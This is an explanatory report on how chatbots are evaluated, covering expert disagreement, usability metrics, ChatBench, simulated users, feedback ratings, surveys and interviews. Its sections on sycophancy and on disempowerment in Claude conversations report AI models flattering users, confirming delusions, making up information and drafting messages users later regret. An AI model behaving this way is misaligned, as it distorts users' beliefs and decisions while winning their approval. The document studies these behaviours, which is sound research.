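Suppose two lawyers each judge the same 80 answers from the housing chatbot and disagree on 16. When they review these together, they find that one lawyer had overlooked a deadline in six cases. In four others, one took "complete" to mean a full answer to the question, and the other took it to mean a full account of the tenant's rights. In the remaining six, both had read the answer correctly and understood the criterion the same way, but one thinks a chatbot should never explain how to withhold rent without telling the tenant to see a lawyer first, and the other thinks a clear warning is enough.

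A second reader or a checklist would reduce the six oversights. The four misunderstandings call for a better definition. The last six disagreements come from different standards, and more careful reading won't remove them. If one lawyer gives such an answer a 1 and the other a 5, the average of 3 represents neither opinion. Asking 20 more lawyers would show how many in the profession hold each view, but the charity would still have to decide which standard its chatbot should meet.

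Evaluators can look for signs of each kind of disagreement before the experts meet to discuss their verdicts. If a lawyer reverses the verdict on the same answer a month later, at least part of the disagreement is noise. If one lawyer consistently fails answers about withholding rent and the other consistently passes them, different standards are the more likely cause. A discussion is less conclusive, because people sometimes give way to a confident colleague.

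Training annotators can correct their mistakes, but it can also hide differences in their standards. ABC-Eval's annotators practised on conversations for which the researchers had already decided the right answers. This is reasonable when the question is whether a chatbot contradicted itself. But if the charity trained its lawyers in the same way to accept a warning about withholding rent, they would agree more often, and the results would no longer show the second lawyer's objection.

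## Experiments that record both users' opinions and measured results

Crowd workers, users and experts can judge a conversation without knowing what the user achieved with it. In an experiment, researchers can give people a task with a known answer, let them use the system, and record both how well they did and what they thought of the system. If the researchers also give the task to the system alone, they can test whether its score predicts how well people do when they use it.

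### Success, speed and satisfaction

Usability researchers were collecting both kinds of measurement long before chatbots built on language models existed. The international standard ISO 9241-11 divides usability into effectiveness (how accurately and completely users do the task), efficiency (the time and effort they spend) and satisfaction. Researchers disagreed about whether the three are correlated. Jakob Nielsen and Jonathan Levy found that in about three quarters of 57 studies, users preferred the interface they performed better with. Frøkjær, Hertzum and Hornbæk (2000) analysed one experiment and a selection of conference papers, and found no correlation between the three.

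For *Meta-Analysis of Correlations Among Usability Measures*, Hornbæk and Law (2007) asked the researchers behind 386 studies for their raw data and received 73 usable datasets. In the table, higher values always mean better results, so a positive correlation between effectiveness and efficiency means that faster users also tended to make fewer mistakes.

| Pair of measures | Average correlation (95% interval) | Studies | Share with a positive correlation |
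|---|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness and efficiency | 0.247 ± 0.059 | 54 | 87% |
| Efficiency and satisfaction | 0.196 ± 0.064 | 45 | 81% |
| Effectiveness and satisfaction | 0.164 ± 0.062 | 39 | 86% |

A correlation of 0.164 means that differences in success account for less than 3% of the variation in satisfaction (0.164² is about 0.027). Noise in the questionnaires explains little of why the correlation is so low. Questionnaires that researchers wrote for their own studies had an average reliability of 0.74, and correcting for that raises the correlation only to 0.19. Success on a handful of tasks is also a noisy measure, so the true correlation is probably somewhat higher.

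The relation between users' opinions and measured results is easier to see in averages. In the studies that recorded both errors and preferences, users made errors about 13% of the time with the interface they preferred and 18% with the others. This may be why Nielsen and Levy, who compared whole interfaces, found more agreement. A team choosing between two designs may well find that users prefer the one with fewer errors, but one user's rating is poor evidence of whether that user succeeded.

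Users were not reliable judges of their own results. In six studies, the correlation between users' measured accuracy and their own assessment of it averaged 0.22, which Hornbæk and Law could not distinguish from zero. It ranged from −0.23 to 0.80, so users evidently judge their accuracy much better on some tasks than on others.

By contrast, *Usability and User Experience Design and Evaluation* (2021) describes a replication that used a large set of industrial usability studies and found strong correlations among the standard measures. *Correlations Among Prototypical Usability Metrics* (2009) concluded from such data that there is a general quality of usability with an objective and a subjective side. The timing of the satisfaction questions may explain part of the conflict. Hornbæk and Law note that an earlier study with correlations of about 0.5 had asked about satisfaction after every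 task, while most of their 73 studies asked only once or twice per participant. A rating given right after a task can reflect the user's failure on that task, but a single rating at the end also covers everything else the user noticed.

### ChatBench

Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025), in *ChatBench*, tested how well a language model's own score predicts what people achieve with it. They took 396 multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning from MMLU, a widely used benchmark, and measured accuracy on the same questions in three conditions:

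- User alone: participants answered without help.
- Model alone: GPT-4o and the much weaker Llama-3.1-8b each answered every question 50 times. In the letter-only version, which many published benchmarks use, the model could reply only with A, B, C or D. In the free-text version it replied as it liked, and GPT-4o then extracted the answer it had chosen.
- User with model: participants chatted with one of the two models, without knowing which, and then chose an answer. Some had to try the question alone first, while others went straight to the chatbot.

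The main study had 650 paid participants, who earned an extra ten cents for each correct answer. The researchers assigned them at random to a subject, a model and one of the two orders.

The letter-only score differed from the accuracy of people using the model by 21 percentage points on average, and the free-text score differed by 10. The answer format therefore explains part of the problem with ordinary benchmarks. But the free-text score also poorly predicted which questions people would get right. Its correlation with their accuracy on each question was about 0.45. If people using the model had been as accurate on each question as the model alone, the correlation would still have been 0.88 to 0.94 after sampling noise, so noise isn't the main reason the correlation was low.

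GPT-4o's lead over Llama also shrank when people used the models. It was 25 points on average when the models were tested alone, but 9 points with users who went straight to the chatbot and 5 with users who tried the question first. An organisation that wants to run a small model on its own computers might reject Llama after seeing the 25-point gap but accept it after seeing the smaller ones.

Chang and colleagues give two reasons for this. One is that people leave things out. A benchmark gives the model the full question and all the answer options, whereas participants often asked something related but different, or omitted a number that the calculation needed. Participants more or less repeated the question, received an answer and submitted it in only 34% of conversations. The researchers also looked at conversations where the participant got a question wrong that GPT-4o alone always got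 right. GPT-4o gave the right answer in only 36% of these, a wrong one in 21% and no clear answer in 43%, so most of these participants never received a correct answer they could have ignored. The same could happen with the housing chatbot if every test question includes the date the notice arrived but real tenants don't think to mention it.

The other reason is that people sometimes catch or work around a model's mistakes, and Llama made more of them. With GPT-4o, users did worse than the model alone on 57% of the questions and better on 15%. With Llama, they did worse on 39% and better on 44%. The gap between the two models was therefore smaller when people used them than when the models answered alone.

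People can catch some of an AI's errors and still be misled by others. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) reanalysed an experiment in which people received an AI's answers but could not converse with it. On all 23 items the AI got wrong, people with its help did worse than people working alone. They still did better overall, because they gained 6 to 25 points, depending on the task, on the items the AI got right.

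### A flight manual and ten medical scenarios

Both ChatBench models date from 2024, and newer ones may ask for missing information more often. Two studies published in 2026, which also used models from 2024, extended the comparison to other tasks and reached opposite results.

Froma, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2026), in *Seeking Information with RAG-Assistants*, asked 112 people nine questions about a flight manual of more than 400 pages. Participants could search the manual themselves or ask a chatbot that looked up passages in it. The chatbot ran on a Llama model with 3, 8 or 70 billion parameters. With all three models, people using the chatbot answered more accurately than it did when it received each question once. The gap in accuracy between the 8- and 70-billion versions disappeared when people used them, as in ChatBench, but accuracy with the smallest model remained lower.

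Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, found that models identified relevant medical conditions far more often on their own than people did when using them. The study gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of everyday medical situations and asked them which conditions might be relevant and what kind of care to seek. Three groups each used one model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), while a control group used whatever sources they normally would, mostly web searches and health websites. Given the full scenario directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. Participants using the models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, a lower rate than the control group's. Both sets of participants were about equally good at choosing the right level of care.

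The transcripts show where information was lost. A relevant condition came up in only 66% to 73% of the conversations, depending on the model. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the participant's first message gave only part of the necessary information. Participants then had to choose among the models' suggestions, which averaged 2.2 conditions per conversation. About a third of these suggestions were correct, and participants' choices were correct only slightly more often.

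The two tasks differed in what people had to contribute. Participants with the flight manual most often pasted the question into the chatbot, and they could check the reply against the manual. The medical participants had to decide which details mattered and had no comparable source to check against. Even with the manual, people missed errors. When asked how long it takes to turn a plane around, the chatbot often gave the time for a full circle, and many participants copied the answer without noticing that turning around takes only half a circle.

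Froma and colleagues also asked participants ten questions about the chatbot and combined the answers into a summary score. The smallest model averaged 7.0, the middle one 4.4 and the largest 7.7. Only the difference between the middle and largest models was statistically significant, although people were about equally accurate with both. People were more accurate with the middle model than with the smallest, but they didn't rate it higher. Participants never learned which of their answers were correct, so they had to rate the chatbot without knowing how much it had helped.

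### Flattery and perceived learning

Some features of a reply can raise users' ratings while making their decisions worse. The best-studied is sycophancy, a language model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, tested it in two experiments. In the first, 804 people imagined being someone whom most people considered to be in the wrong in a conflict, then read a reply that either took that person's side or did not. In the second, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives for eight rounds with a chatbot, which the researchers had set up to be sycophantic for only some of them. The table shows how much higher or lower the ratings were with sycophantic replies.

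| Participants' rating of | Reading about a conflict | Discussing their own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| How right they were | +62% | +25% |
| Their willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −10% |
| The quality of the replies | +9% | +9% |

Participants also trusted the sycophantic chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. A developer who relied on ratings alone would choose the version that left people less willing to apologise. OpenAI ran into this problem with an update to GPT-4o in 2025.

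The evidence that people's judgement got worse is weaker in the second experiment than in the first, because nobody had established who was right in each participant's conflict. Some of those who became more confident may have had good reason. In both experiments, the researchers measured what people said they would do, not whether they apologised.

Developers can also build this preference into a model by training it on users' ratings. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 530 people from 52 countries talk to four chatbots without knowing which was which. Two of the chatbots had extra training on ratings that these and other people had given two years earlier. Participants preferred those two, which a model judge scored as about half a point more sycophantic on a ten-point scale. For replies of equal length, each additional point of sycophancy was associated with a rating 2.25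 points higher out of 100. The association was stronger for concrete advice, at 4.88 points, so participants were not rewarding sycophancy alone.

Even within one session, different measures of preference can favour different chatbots. In 72% of cases, the chatbot a participant rated highest was also the one they would pay most for. But participants' stated preferences matched their behaviour, such as which chatbot they answered first or wrote to most, in only about 30% to 39% of cases. With four chatbots, chance alone would produce about 25%.

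Evaluations of tutoring systems should similarly compare how much students think they have learned with how well they do on a test without the tutor. Smooth explanations can make a subject feel easy, and a student who leaves the difficult steps to the tutor may not notice what they can't yet do alone. *Large language models improve clinical decision making of medical students* reports a randomised trial in which students practised with patients simulated by a language model and received structured feedback. Their clinical decisions improved, and they found the conversations authentic. But a student can find a simulated patient convincing and still misjudge how much the practice helped, so realism ratings can't replace measures of perceived or tested learning.

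### Cause, duration and stakes

Cheng and colleagues randomly assigned who received sycophantic replies, so they can attribute the difference between the groups to sycophancy. Usage records seldom allow this, since people who choose a flattering chatbot may have been surer of themselves to begin with. Kirk and colleagues showed all four chatbots to everyone, so they can attribute the difference in ratings to the chatbots. They can't attribute it to sycophancy itself, because they did not vary sycophancy separately, and a more sycophantic reply may also have been warmer or better written. The usability correlations are not evidence of cause either, since satisfied users may succeed more often because they try harder.

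These experiments were also short. Participants spent about 25 minutes with the flight manual and 52 minutes on average in PRISM-X. A single session can't show whether, over months, people would tire of flattery, come to depend on it, or learn which details a medical chatbot needs.

Participants also had little at stake. Those in the medical study were paid £2.25 to read about someone else's symptoms. A person who is ill knows the symptoms first-hand and has a strong reason to keep asking questions, but may also be frightened or in pain, so it is hard to predict whether real patients would do better or worse than the participants.

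### Simulated users

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so many researchers have a second language model play the user. This simulated user receives a goal and some background, writes messages to the chatbot, and sometimes fills in a questionnaire afterwards. Unlike an ordinary model judge, it takes part in the conversation.

Some comparisons of simulated users with real people are encouraging. *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) used 909 conversations in which people worked with a chatbot on mathematics or on writing a document. When the simulated users received a profile of a person's background and writing style, their ratings had a rank correlation of about 0.7 with human ratings. In PRISM-X, simulated versions of the participants rated the four chatbots much as the real ones had, with a correlation of 0.98 between the overall results.

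That correlation covers only four chatbots, and it does not show how poorly the simulation predicted individuals. The simulated users picked the same favourite as the person they imitated in 32% of cases, compared with 25% for guessing. People's own ratings and rankings, which the researchers collected separately, gave the same favourite 69% of the time. A developer who wants to adapt a chatbot to each user needs these individual predictions to be right.

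Simulated users can also make a system look too successful. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play customers in 165 airline and shopping tasks from τ-bench, a test of customer-service chatbots. They then repeated the tasks with 31 simulated users. The chatbot, which ran on GPT-5.2, completed 63.6% of the tasks with people. It did better with most of the simulated users based on general-purpose models, completing up to 77.8% of the tasks.

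The simulated customers were easier to help. They gave their details up front, stayed polite and rarely complained when the chatbot made a mistake. People wrote short messages 29% of the time, compared with 1% for GPT-4o in the same role. Better models were not reliably better at playing users, and prompting one of them to behave more like a person made it less like people overall. In the medical study, simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than real participants, and they had difficulty with different scenarios than people did. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) cites research that found a "curse of knowledge" in simulated searchers and pupils. A model given the whole scenario in its instructions has difficulty acting like someone who doesn't know which details matter.

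An average can hide a simulation's errors on individual tasks. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) used 18 shopping tasks from τ-bench, three at each of six levels of difficulty, ranging from tasks on which the chatbot never succeeded with a simulated user to tasks on which it always did. The simulated average was therefore 50%, not far from the 45.2% that the chatbot achieved with people in the United States. But on the tasks where it had never succeeded with simulated users, it succeeded with 30.8% of people, and on those where it had succeeded 60% of the time, it succeeded with only 39.0%. Chance may explain part of the first difference, because the researchers ran each task only five times in simulation. A task with a true success rate of 20% would fail all five times in about a third of cases.

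The simulation also represented some people better than others. Averaged across the difficulty levels, simulated and real success rates differed by 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The chatbot also succeeded less often with the second group (39.4% compared with 50.6%), which a test that used only simulated users would have missed.

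When a simulated user also rates the chatbot, the ratings tend to be too kind. Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-5.1, acting as the user, rated the chatbot as more human-like than people did and was more willing to use it again, but was slightly stricter about whether it had completed the task. People's judgments also conflicted with τ-bench's automatic check, which tests whether the customer database ends up in exactly the right state. People judged 70.6% of the conversations that failed this check to be successful, and a third of those that passed to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. Both people and the check can be wrong, since a customer can't see that the chatbot has changed the wrong order, and the check can reject an acceptable solution that its designers did not foresee. τ-bench also has known errors.

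In *SWE-Together* (2026), four annotators compared real and simulated sessions with programming assistants and mistook the simulated session for the real one in 46% of cases, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing. This shows that the simulated messages looked natural, but not that an assistant would succeed as often with real users as with simulated ones.

Training a simulated user on real conversations can make it better at predicting real users' accuracy. Chang and colleagues built a simulated user for ChatBench and correlated its accuracy on new questions with that of real users. Before training, the correlation was about 0.4, lower than for the free-text benchmark, which involves no user. The simulated user made too few of the mistakes that people make. After training on the conversations from the experiment, the correlation rose to 0.63 with GPT-4o and 0.65 with Llama.

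Testing a chatbot with several simulated users can also reveal when it has merely adapted to one of them. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026), researchers trained assistants on conversations with particular simulated users and then tested them with people. The assistants' weaknesses with people also appeared with simulated users not used in training. Zhou and colleagues still consider a check with people necessary for any claim about real users. They recommend comparing systems broadly with simulated users, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from each domain to see whether the systems rank in the same order.

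## What users do and what they say

In most experiments, researchers choose the tasks. Once a system is in daily use, its operator can observe what people choose to do with it and ask them what they think of it. Usage records, surveys and interviews often conflict, partly because they cover different people at different moments.

### Feedback buttons

Most chatbots show a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down button beside each reply, but few people click either. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) analysed a chat tool for software developers in which users gave feedback on about 200 turns, or 0.6% of the total, in 2% of conversations.

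The thumbs-up rate depends on who clicks as well as on how satisfied people are. Suppose users are satisfied with 7,000 of 10,000 conversations, and they rate 0.5% of the satisfying conversations and 1% of the disappointing ones. The operator receives 35 thumbs up and 30 thumbs down, a positive rate of 54% when the true figure is 70%. If users later rate only 0.5% of the disappointing conversations, thumbs down fall to 15 and the positive rate rises to 70%, even though satisfaction hasn't changed.

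A thumbs down may mean that the reply was wrong, too long, or a refusal to help. Several participants in *Feedback by Design* (2026) found it hard to explain why a reply was wrong, and the feedback people gave was often too vague to act on.

*Reading Between the Lines* also estimated satisfaction from the tone of users' messages. This method could be applied to about 67% of conversations. The rest contained only one message from the user, so there was no reaction to analyse.

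Logs also leave out what users do outside the chat. If the housing chatbot drafts a letter to a landlord, the log doesn't show whether the tenant sent it, corrected it first, or asked another chatbot for a second opinion.

### Live A/B tests and public votes

A live A/B test assigns users to versions at random, so any difference between the groups beyond chance comes from the version. Suppose the housing charity gives 5,000 tenants the old chatbot and 5,000 a new one, and 20% of the first group and 22% of the second return within a month. The margin of error for this 2-point difference is 1.96 × √(0.20 × 0.80/5,000 + 0.22 × 0.78/5,000), or 1.6 percentage points, so the new version probably brings more tenants back. But the test can't show whether they return because they trust the chatbot or because its first answer left something out.

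The operator also has to count people rather than messages, because treating one tenant's 300 messages as 300 independent observations makes the margin of error far too small. A short test mainly measures immediate reactions, including curiosity about anything new.

On public voting sites such as Chatbot Arena, visitors type a question, see replies from two unnamed models side by side, and vote for the better one. The site converts the votes into ratings, typically on a scale where

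probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / 400))

A model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of their contests. The formula uses only the difference between the ratings, so it can't show whether either model is good. A model gains as much from giving the better of two bad legal answers as from giving the better of two excellent ones. The voters are volunteers who choose their own questions and normally vote before acting on an answer.

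### Disempowerment in conversations with Claude

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, January 2026) is the largest published comparison of what users approve of with what may harm them. It covers 1.5 million conversations from one week of December 2025 on the consumer version of Claude, the chatbot made by Anthropic, where two of the four authors worked. The paper defines a person as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions conflict with their values.

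A transcript rarely shows what someone's values are or what they did next, so the study mainly measured disempowerment potential, meaning whether a conversation was the kind that could have these effects. A smaller model first filtered out clearly irrelevant conversations, and Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" in three categories. The frequencies in the table are from Anthropic's summary of the study.

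| Category of potential | What happens in the conversation | A severe case | Frequency of severe cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The AI could lead the user to false beliefs | It confirms a delusion or makes up information | About 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgement distortion | The user leaves moral judgements to the AI | The user trusts only the AI's view of right and wrong | About 1 in 2,100 |
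| Action distortion | The user leaves decisions that involve their values to the AI | The user hands over many decisions in several areas of life | About 1 in 6,000 |

All three can occur in one conversation. For example, a user asks whether their partner is manipulative. Claude agrees without question (reality), tells the user to put self-protection before communication (value judgement), and writes a confrontational message that the user sends unchanged (action).

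Sharma and colleagues call disempowerment "actualized" when the transcript contains signs that it has happened, such as regret or steps taken on the basis of a false belief. They found signs of actualized reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations and of actualized action distortion in 0.018%, but none for value judgements. The true rates are probably higher, because a user who regrets following Claude's advice may never return to the conversation to say so.

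The model's ratings were within one level of human ratings in over 95% of cases. That is a lenient test on a four-level scale, especially because the feedback analysis depends on distinguishing "mild" from "moderate".

### Thumbs-up rates before and after the consequences

To find out how users felt about such conversations, Sharma and colleagues applied the same classification to 563,612 conversations that users had rated between October 2024 and November 2025. Overall, 79.8% of the ratings were thumbs up. The table compares each category with that baseline.

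| Category | Moderate or severe potential | Signs that it had happened |
|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | Above baseline | Above baseline |
| Value judgement distortion | Above baseline | Well below baseline |
| Action distortion | Above baseline | Well below baseline |

Timing is a plausible explanation. A user who rates advice right after receiving it can judge whether it sounds right, but not what will happen when they follow it. Some users sent romantic interests or relatives messages that Claude had drafted, then came back to the same conversation and wrote that they regretted it. The analysis covered only the part of each conversation before the rated message, so these users had expressed their regret before they gave the rating.

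Users who never discover a mistake don't lower their ratings as time passes. Most of the people who had adopted false beliefs, for example about a conspiracy against them, went on believing them. They had no reason to think Claude had served them badly, and their conversations still had a thumbs-up rate above the baseline.

The definitions also partly explain the contrast. Regret was one of the main signs of actualized action and value judgement distortion, and people who express regret are likely to click thumbs down. One sign of actualized reality distortion was a statement such as "you've opened my eyes", which is close to praise. The rate for value judgements may also be based on few conversations, since the researchers found no actualized cases of this kind in their sample of 1.5 million.

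Users' higher ratings of replies with disempowerment potential agree with the experiments on flattery. But Sharma and colleagues didn't assign replies at random, so they can't tell how the same users would have rated a more cautious answer. They found the same pattern in every subject area, so the mix of topics doesn't explain it.

Timing could explain a little of the difference. Disempowerment potential became more common, particularly after May 2025, while the overall thumbs-up rate rose from 75.7% in October 2024 to 83.7% a year later. Conversations with disempowerment potential therefore come disproportionately from months when ratings were higher overall. If all of them had come from June to October 2025, the appropriate baseline would be about 83% instead of 79.8%. Comparing conversations within the same month would remove this effect.

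Similar trends also complicate the study's test of whether subjects were more popular in months when they had more disempowerment potential. The correlation was 0.92 for mental health and −0.92 for software development. But two quantities that change steadily over about 14 months will correlate strongly even if neither affects the other. Software development's share of rated conversations happened to fall while disempowerment potential was generally rising.

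Developers may use such ratings to train a preference model, which scores replies so that a chatbot can learn to produce the kind people like. Sharma and colleagues tested one on 360 artificial conversations that invited disempowering replies. Choosing the replies it scored highest neither substantially raised nor lowered the share of disempowering ones. The model was trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, which may have offset some of the users' short-term preferences.

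An operator could measure the effect of timing more directly by asking the same users to rate a conversation immediately and again a month later. The second rating would require a survey, because most people don't reopen an old chat to review it.

### Rating scales, non-response, recall and agreement

Researchers can use surveys to learn what no log contains, such as whether a user's letter to a landlord worked. But the answers depend on how the scale is worded, who replies and what they remember.

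Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026) shows why readers need to know a scale's labels to interpret an average score. Claude read open-ended answers from 80,508 users and rated how much more productive AI had made each person. On a conventional seven-point scale, almost every answer scored 6 or 7. To separate moderate gains from large ones, Anthropic changed the labels so that 1 meant less productive, 2 meant no change, and 3 to 7 meant increasingly large gains. The average was 5.1, which means "substantially more productive" on this scale but would suggest only a slight improvement on a scale with "no change" in the middle.

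Non-response can matter even more. Suppose 20% of the people an operator invites complete a survey, and 80% of those respondents are satisfied. Satisfied respondents then make up 16% of everyone invited. The 80% who didn't respond could all be satisfied or all dissatisfied, so the true share of satisfied invitees could be anywhere from 16% to 96%. Most non-respondents probably don't differ that much from respondents, but the operator can't confirm this from the survey alone.

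Inviting people at random only partly solves this problem. For its monthly Economic Index Survey, Anthropic (2026) invites a random selection of people with personal Claude accounts, but they choose whether to take part. The June 2026 edition of Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, analysed answers from about 9,700 respondents. About 30% worked in computing or mathematics, compared with 4% of employees in the United States, and only 12% were women. Analysts can give more weight to under-represented groups such as women, but this doesn't correct for any differences between the women who replied and those who didn't.

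Users make recall errors when a question covers a long period. Someone who has had 60 conversations with a chatbot can't average them accurately, and the most recent or most annoying ones come to mind first. A question about one conversation that has just ended is easier to answer, but the user doesn't yet know the consequences. An operator who wants both accurate memories and informed judgements has to ask right after the conversation and again later.

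Some people also tend to agree with a statement whatever it says, which survey researchers call acquiescence. Including the opposite statement can reveal this. If 80% of tenants agree that "the chatbot understood my problem" and 35% agree that "the chatbot misunderstood my problem", the two add up to 115%, so at least 15% must have agreed with both. A survey with only the first statement would not have shown this overlap. Asking tenants to choose between the two statements avoids the problem.

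### Semi-structured interviews and thematic analysis

In a semi-structured interview, the interviewer keeps to a guide but can follow up on anything unexpected. Suppose a tenant says the housing chatbot is "fine for simple things". The interviewer can ask about the last time it wasn't fine, and may learn that the tenant now asks about rent arrears and repairs separately because the chatbot mishandles them when they come together. A survey would have recorded a satisfied user, and a log would show two short, successful conversations, so neither would reveal the workaround or the unmet need behind it.

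In thematic analysis, analysts group the codes from the transcripts into broader themes. They might group the codes "asks two separate questions" and "leaves out the arrears" under a theme about simplifying a case so that the chatbot can handle it. They then reread the transcripts to check that the theme fits the participants' accounts and to look for cases that contradict it.

Researchers disagree about whether two people should code the same transcripts and measure their agreement. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026), which had one researcher code 57 interviews with AI practitioners, argues against requiring this, on the grounds that coding is an interpretation and demanding agreement imposes the standards of a different kind of research. This defence is reasonable when the aim is to understand how people think, but weaker when a study reports the percentage of interviewees who hold a view,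 because that percentage depends on one person's judgement of which answers count.

The 57 interviews involved only 44 people, because 13 took part in both 2021 and 2023. The researchers aimed for saturation, which helps cover the range of views but doesn't show how common each view is among AI practitioners.

Interviewing more people doesn't by itself show how common a concern is. In Anthropic's study of 80,508 interviews, about a fifth of participants voiced concern about AI displacing workers. The interviewer hadn't asked everyone directly about their own job, so people who didn't mention displacement may have been unconcerned or talking about something else. Similarly, 42% gave no clear indication of whether AI had made them more productive. Anthropic recommends confirming the findings with structured surveys that ask about these topics directly.

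### Anthropic's 1,250 interviews and its usage data

In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) published 1,250 interviews about AI at work. It used crowdsourcing platforms to recruit 1,000 people from a range of occupations, 125 creative professionals and 125 scientists. Anthropic Interviewer, a tool that runs on Claude, drafted the questions for researchers to edit. It then interviewed each person by text for 10 to 15 minutes and helped analyse the transcripts.

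The interviews include much that logs don't record. A fact-checker described keeping quiet about using AI after a colleague said they hated it. A mathematician said that checking an AI's output took as long as doing the work. Scientists wanted help forming hypotheses but mostly used AI to write and debug code. In 79% of their interviews, they named trust and reliability as the main barrier. An operator looking only at its logs would see many requests for code and few for hypotheses, and might conclude that scientists weren't interested in that kind of help.

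Anthropic also compared the interviews with an earlier analysis of Claude conversations. That analysis distinguishes augmentation, where the AI and the user work on a task together, from automation, where the AI does the task directly.

| | Augmentation | Automation | What the percentages count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews | 65% | 35% | People, by AI's main role in their work |
| Usage data | 47% | 49% | Tasks in Claude conversations |

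The percentages for usage data don't add up to 100 because some conversations didn't fit either category.

The two rows could both be right, because one counts people and the other counts tasks. Suppose 100 people all describe themselves accurately. Sixty-five mainly collaborate with AI, and each does seven augmentation tasks and three automation tasks a week. The other 35 mainly delegate, and each does six augmentation tasks and 14 automation tasks a week, twice as many in total. Together, the 100 people do 665 augmentation tasks (65 × 7 + 35 × 6) and 685 automation tasks (65 × 3 + 35 × 14). So 65% of the people mainly collaborate, but only 49% of the tasks are augmentation.

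There would be a gap even if everyone did the same number of tasks. If each person had ten tasks a week in the same proportions, 56% of the tasks would be augmentation. A person's main use leaves out their other uses, which a count of tasks includes.

The categories may also mean different things to users and analysts. The Economic Index counts a conversation as automation if the user gives a single instruction or if the exchange is a "feedback loop", such as asking Claude to edit an email and then to make it more casual. A user who asks for several revisions may well call that working together.

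### Data that would separate the explanations

Anthropic offers five possible explanations for the difference, without choosing between them. The tests in the table are suggestions.

| Anthropic's explanation | Data that would test it |
|---|---|
| The interviewees differ from the people in the usage data | Interviews and usage records from the same people |
| Conversations look more automated than they are, because users edit the output afterwards | Finished documents, compared with what Claude wrote |
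| People use different AI providers for different tasks | A diary that covers every AI tool a person uses |
| People's descriptions differ from what they do | Each person's account of one week, compared with that week's records |
| People see their use as more collaborative than their conversations suggest | Users' own labels for conversations that a classifier has also labelled |

The last two are difficult to separate because in both, people describe more collaboration than the records show. Showing users their own transcripts would help. If they label a conversation as automation but told the interviewer they mostly collaborate, the likely cause is poor recall or a wish to make a good impression. If they read the transcript and still call it collaboration, they define collaboration differently from the classifier.

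If the disagreement came instead from edits users make after the chat, their accounts and the classifier's labels would differ most for drafts that people go on to revise and least for outputs they normally use unchanged, such as the result of a calculation.

Anthropic could test the effect of counting people instead of tasks by calculating, from its existing usage data, what share of people have mostly augmentation conversations. If that share were close to 65%, the difference in counting could explain most of the gap.

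### The survey linked to usage

The June 2026 Economic Index comes close to providing these data. It links respondents' survey answers to their use of Claude, a method OpenAI and MIT also used in their study of emotional use. Anthropic sampled up to 20 sessions per respondent between mid-May and early June, excluded anyone with fewer than five, and calculated the share of each person's sessions that were automated. Researchers can therefore compare what each person says with what that person does, without differences between two samples affecting the comparison.

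The report's main findings relate the logged automation share to people's expectations, not to their descriptions of how they work with Claude. People whose sessions were more automated thought AI could do more of their work on its own, and were more optimistic about their pay and job security. This suggests that people's perceptions reflect how they use Claude. It doesn't show whether they underestimate how much they delegate, because they could rank themselves correctly against one another and still all describe their use as more collaborative than it is.

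The linked survey therefore shows how to test the explanations but hardly narrows them down. Another question could, such as "In how many of your last ten Claude sessions did you hand over the whole task?" Averages over 9,700 people would be precise, but comparisons between individuals would be noisy. If half of someone's sessions are automated, an estimate from a random sample of 20 sessions has a margin of error of about 22 percentage points, which rises to about 44 with only five sessions.

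The report also shows that the answer may depend on which product the logs come from. When people produced a blog post or article in the chat window or in Cowork, Anthropic's tool for longer tasks, the median conversation had 13 rounds of back-and-forth. For the same kind of output in Claude Code, its programming tool, the median session had one human prompt. Someone who works in both ways might reasonably describe their use as a long exchange or as a single request.

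Even linked data leave some questions open. Respondents who delegated more to AI were about as likely as others to report learning from it. Anthropic notes that these self-assessments don't rule out a loss of skills, which would take a test to detect.

### Interviews conducted by an AI

An AI interviewer made it practical to hold 1,250 interviews, but it may have changed what people said. *Can AI interview?* (Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues, 2026) tested this by randomly assigning university students to an AI or a human interviewer. Both used the same text chat and guide, with questions about times the students had needed help with their studies. The analysis covers 41 interviews.

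| | AI interviewer | Human interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Median length of interview | 28.9 minutes | 28.3 minutes |
| Questions per interview | 31 | 14 |
| Total text from the participant | 3,244 characters | 1,968 characters |
| Text per answer | 112 characters | 150 characters |
| How specific the answers were (1 to 5) | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| Participants who skipped questions | 5 of 20 | 0 of 21 |

The AI asked more questions mainly because it took about 3 seconds to write one, while the human interviewers took 39. The researchers' limit of 44 questions per interview also affected the count, since seven of the AI's 20 interviews reached it. Guven and colleagues point out that more text doesn't necessarily mean richer material. The students' individual answers to the AI were also shorter, though that difference could be due to chance.

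Answers were almost always on topic with both interviewers. The small difference in how specific the answers were could be due to chance, but the study was too small to rule out an advantage of up to about 0.7 points on the five-point scale for the human interviewer.

The clearest disadvantage of the AI interviewer was that students skipped questions. They may have found it less awkward to refuse a machine, treated the interview more like a questionnaire, or grown tired of repetitive follow-up questions. The results describe an AI interviewer that works properly, because the researchers discarded four AI interviews from the first day, when the system repeated questions and once produced long, irrelevant passages.

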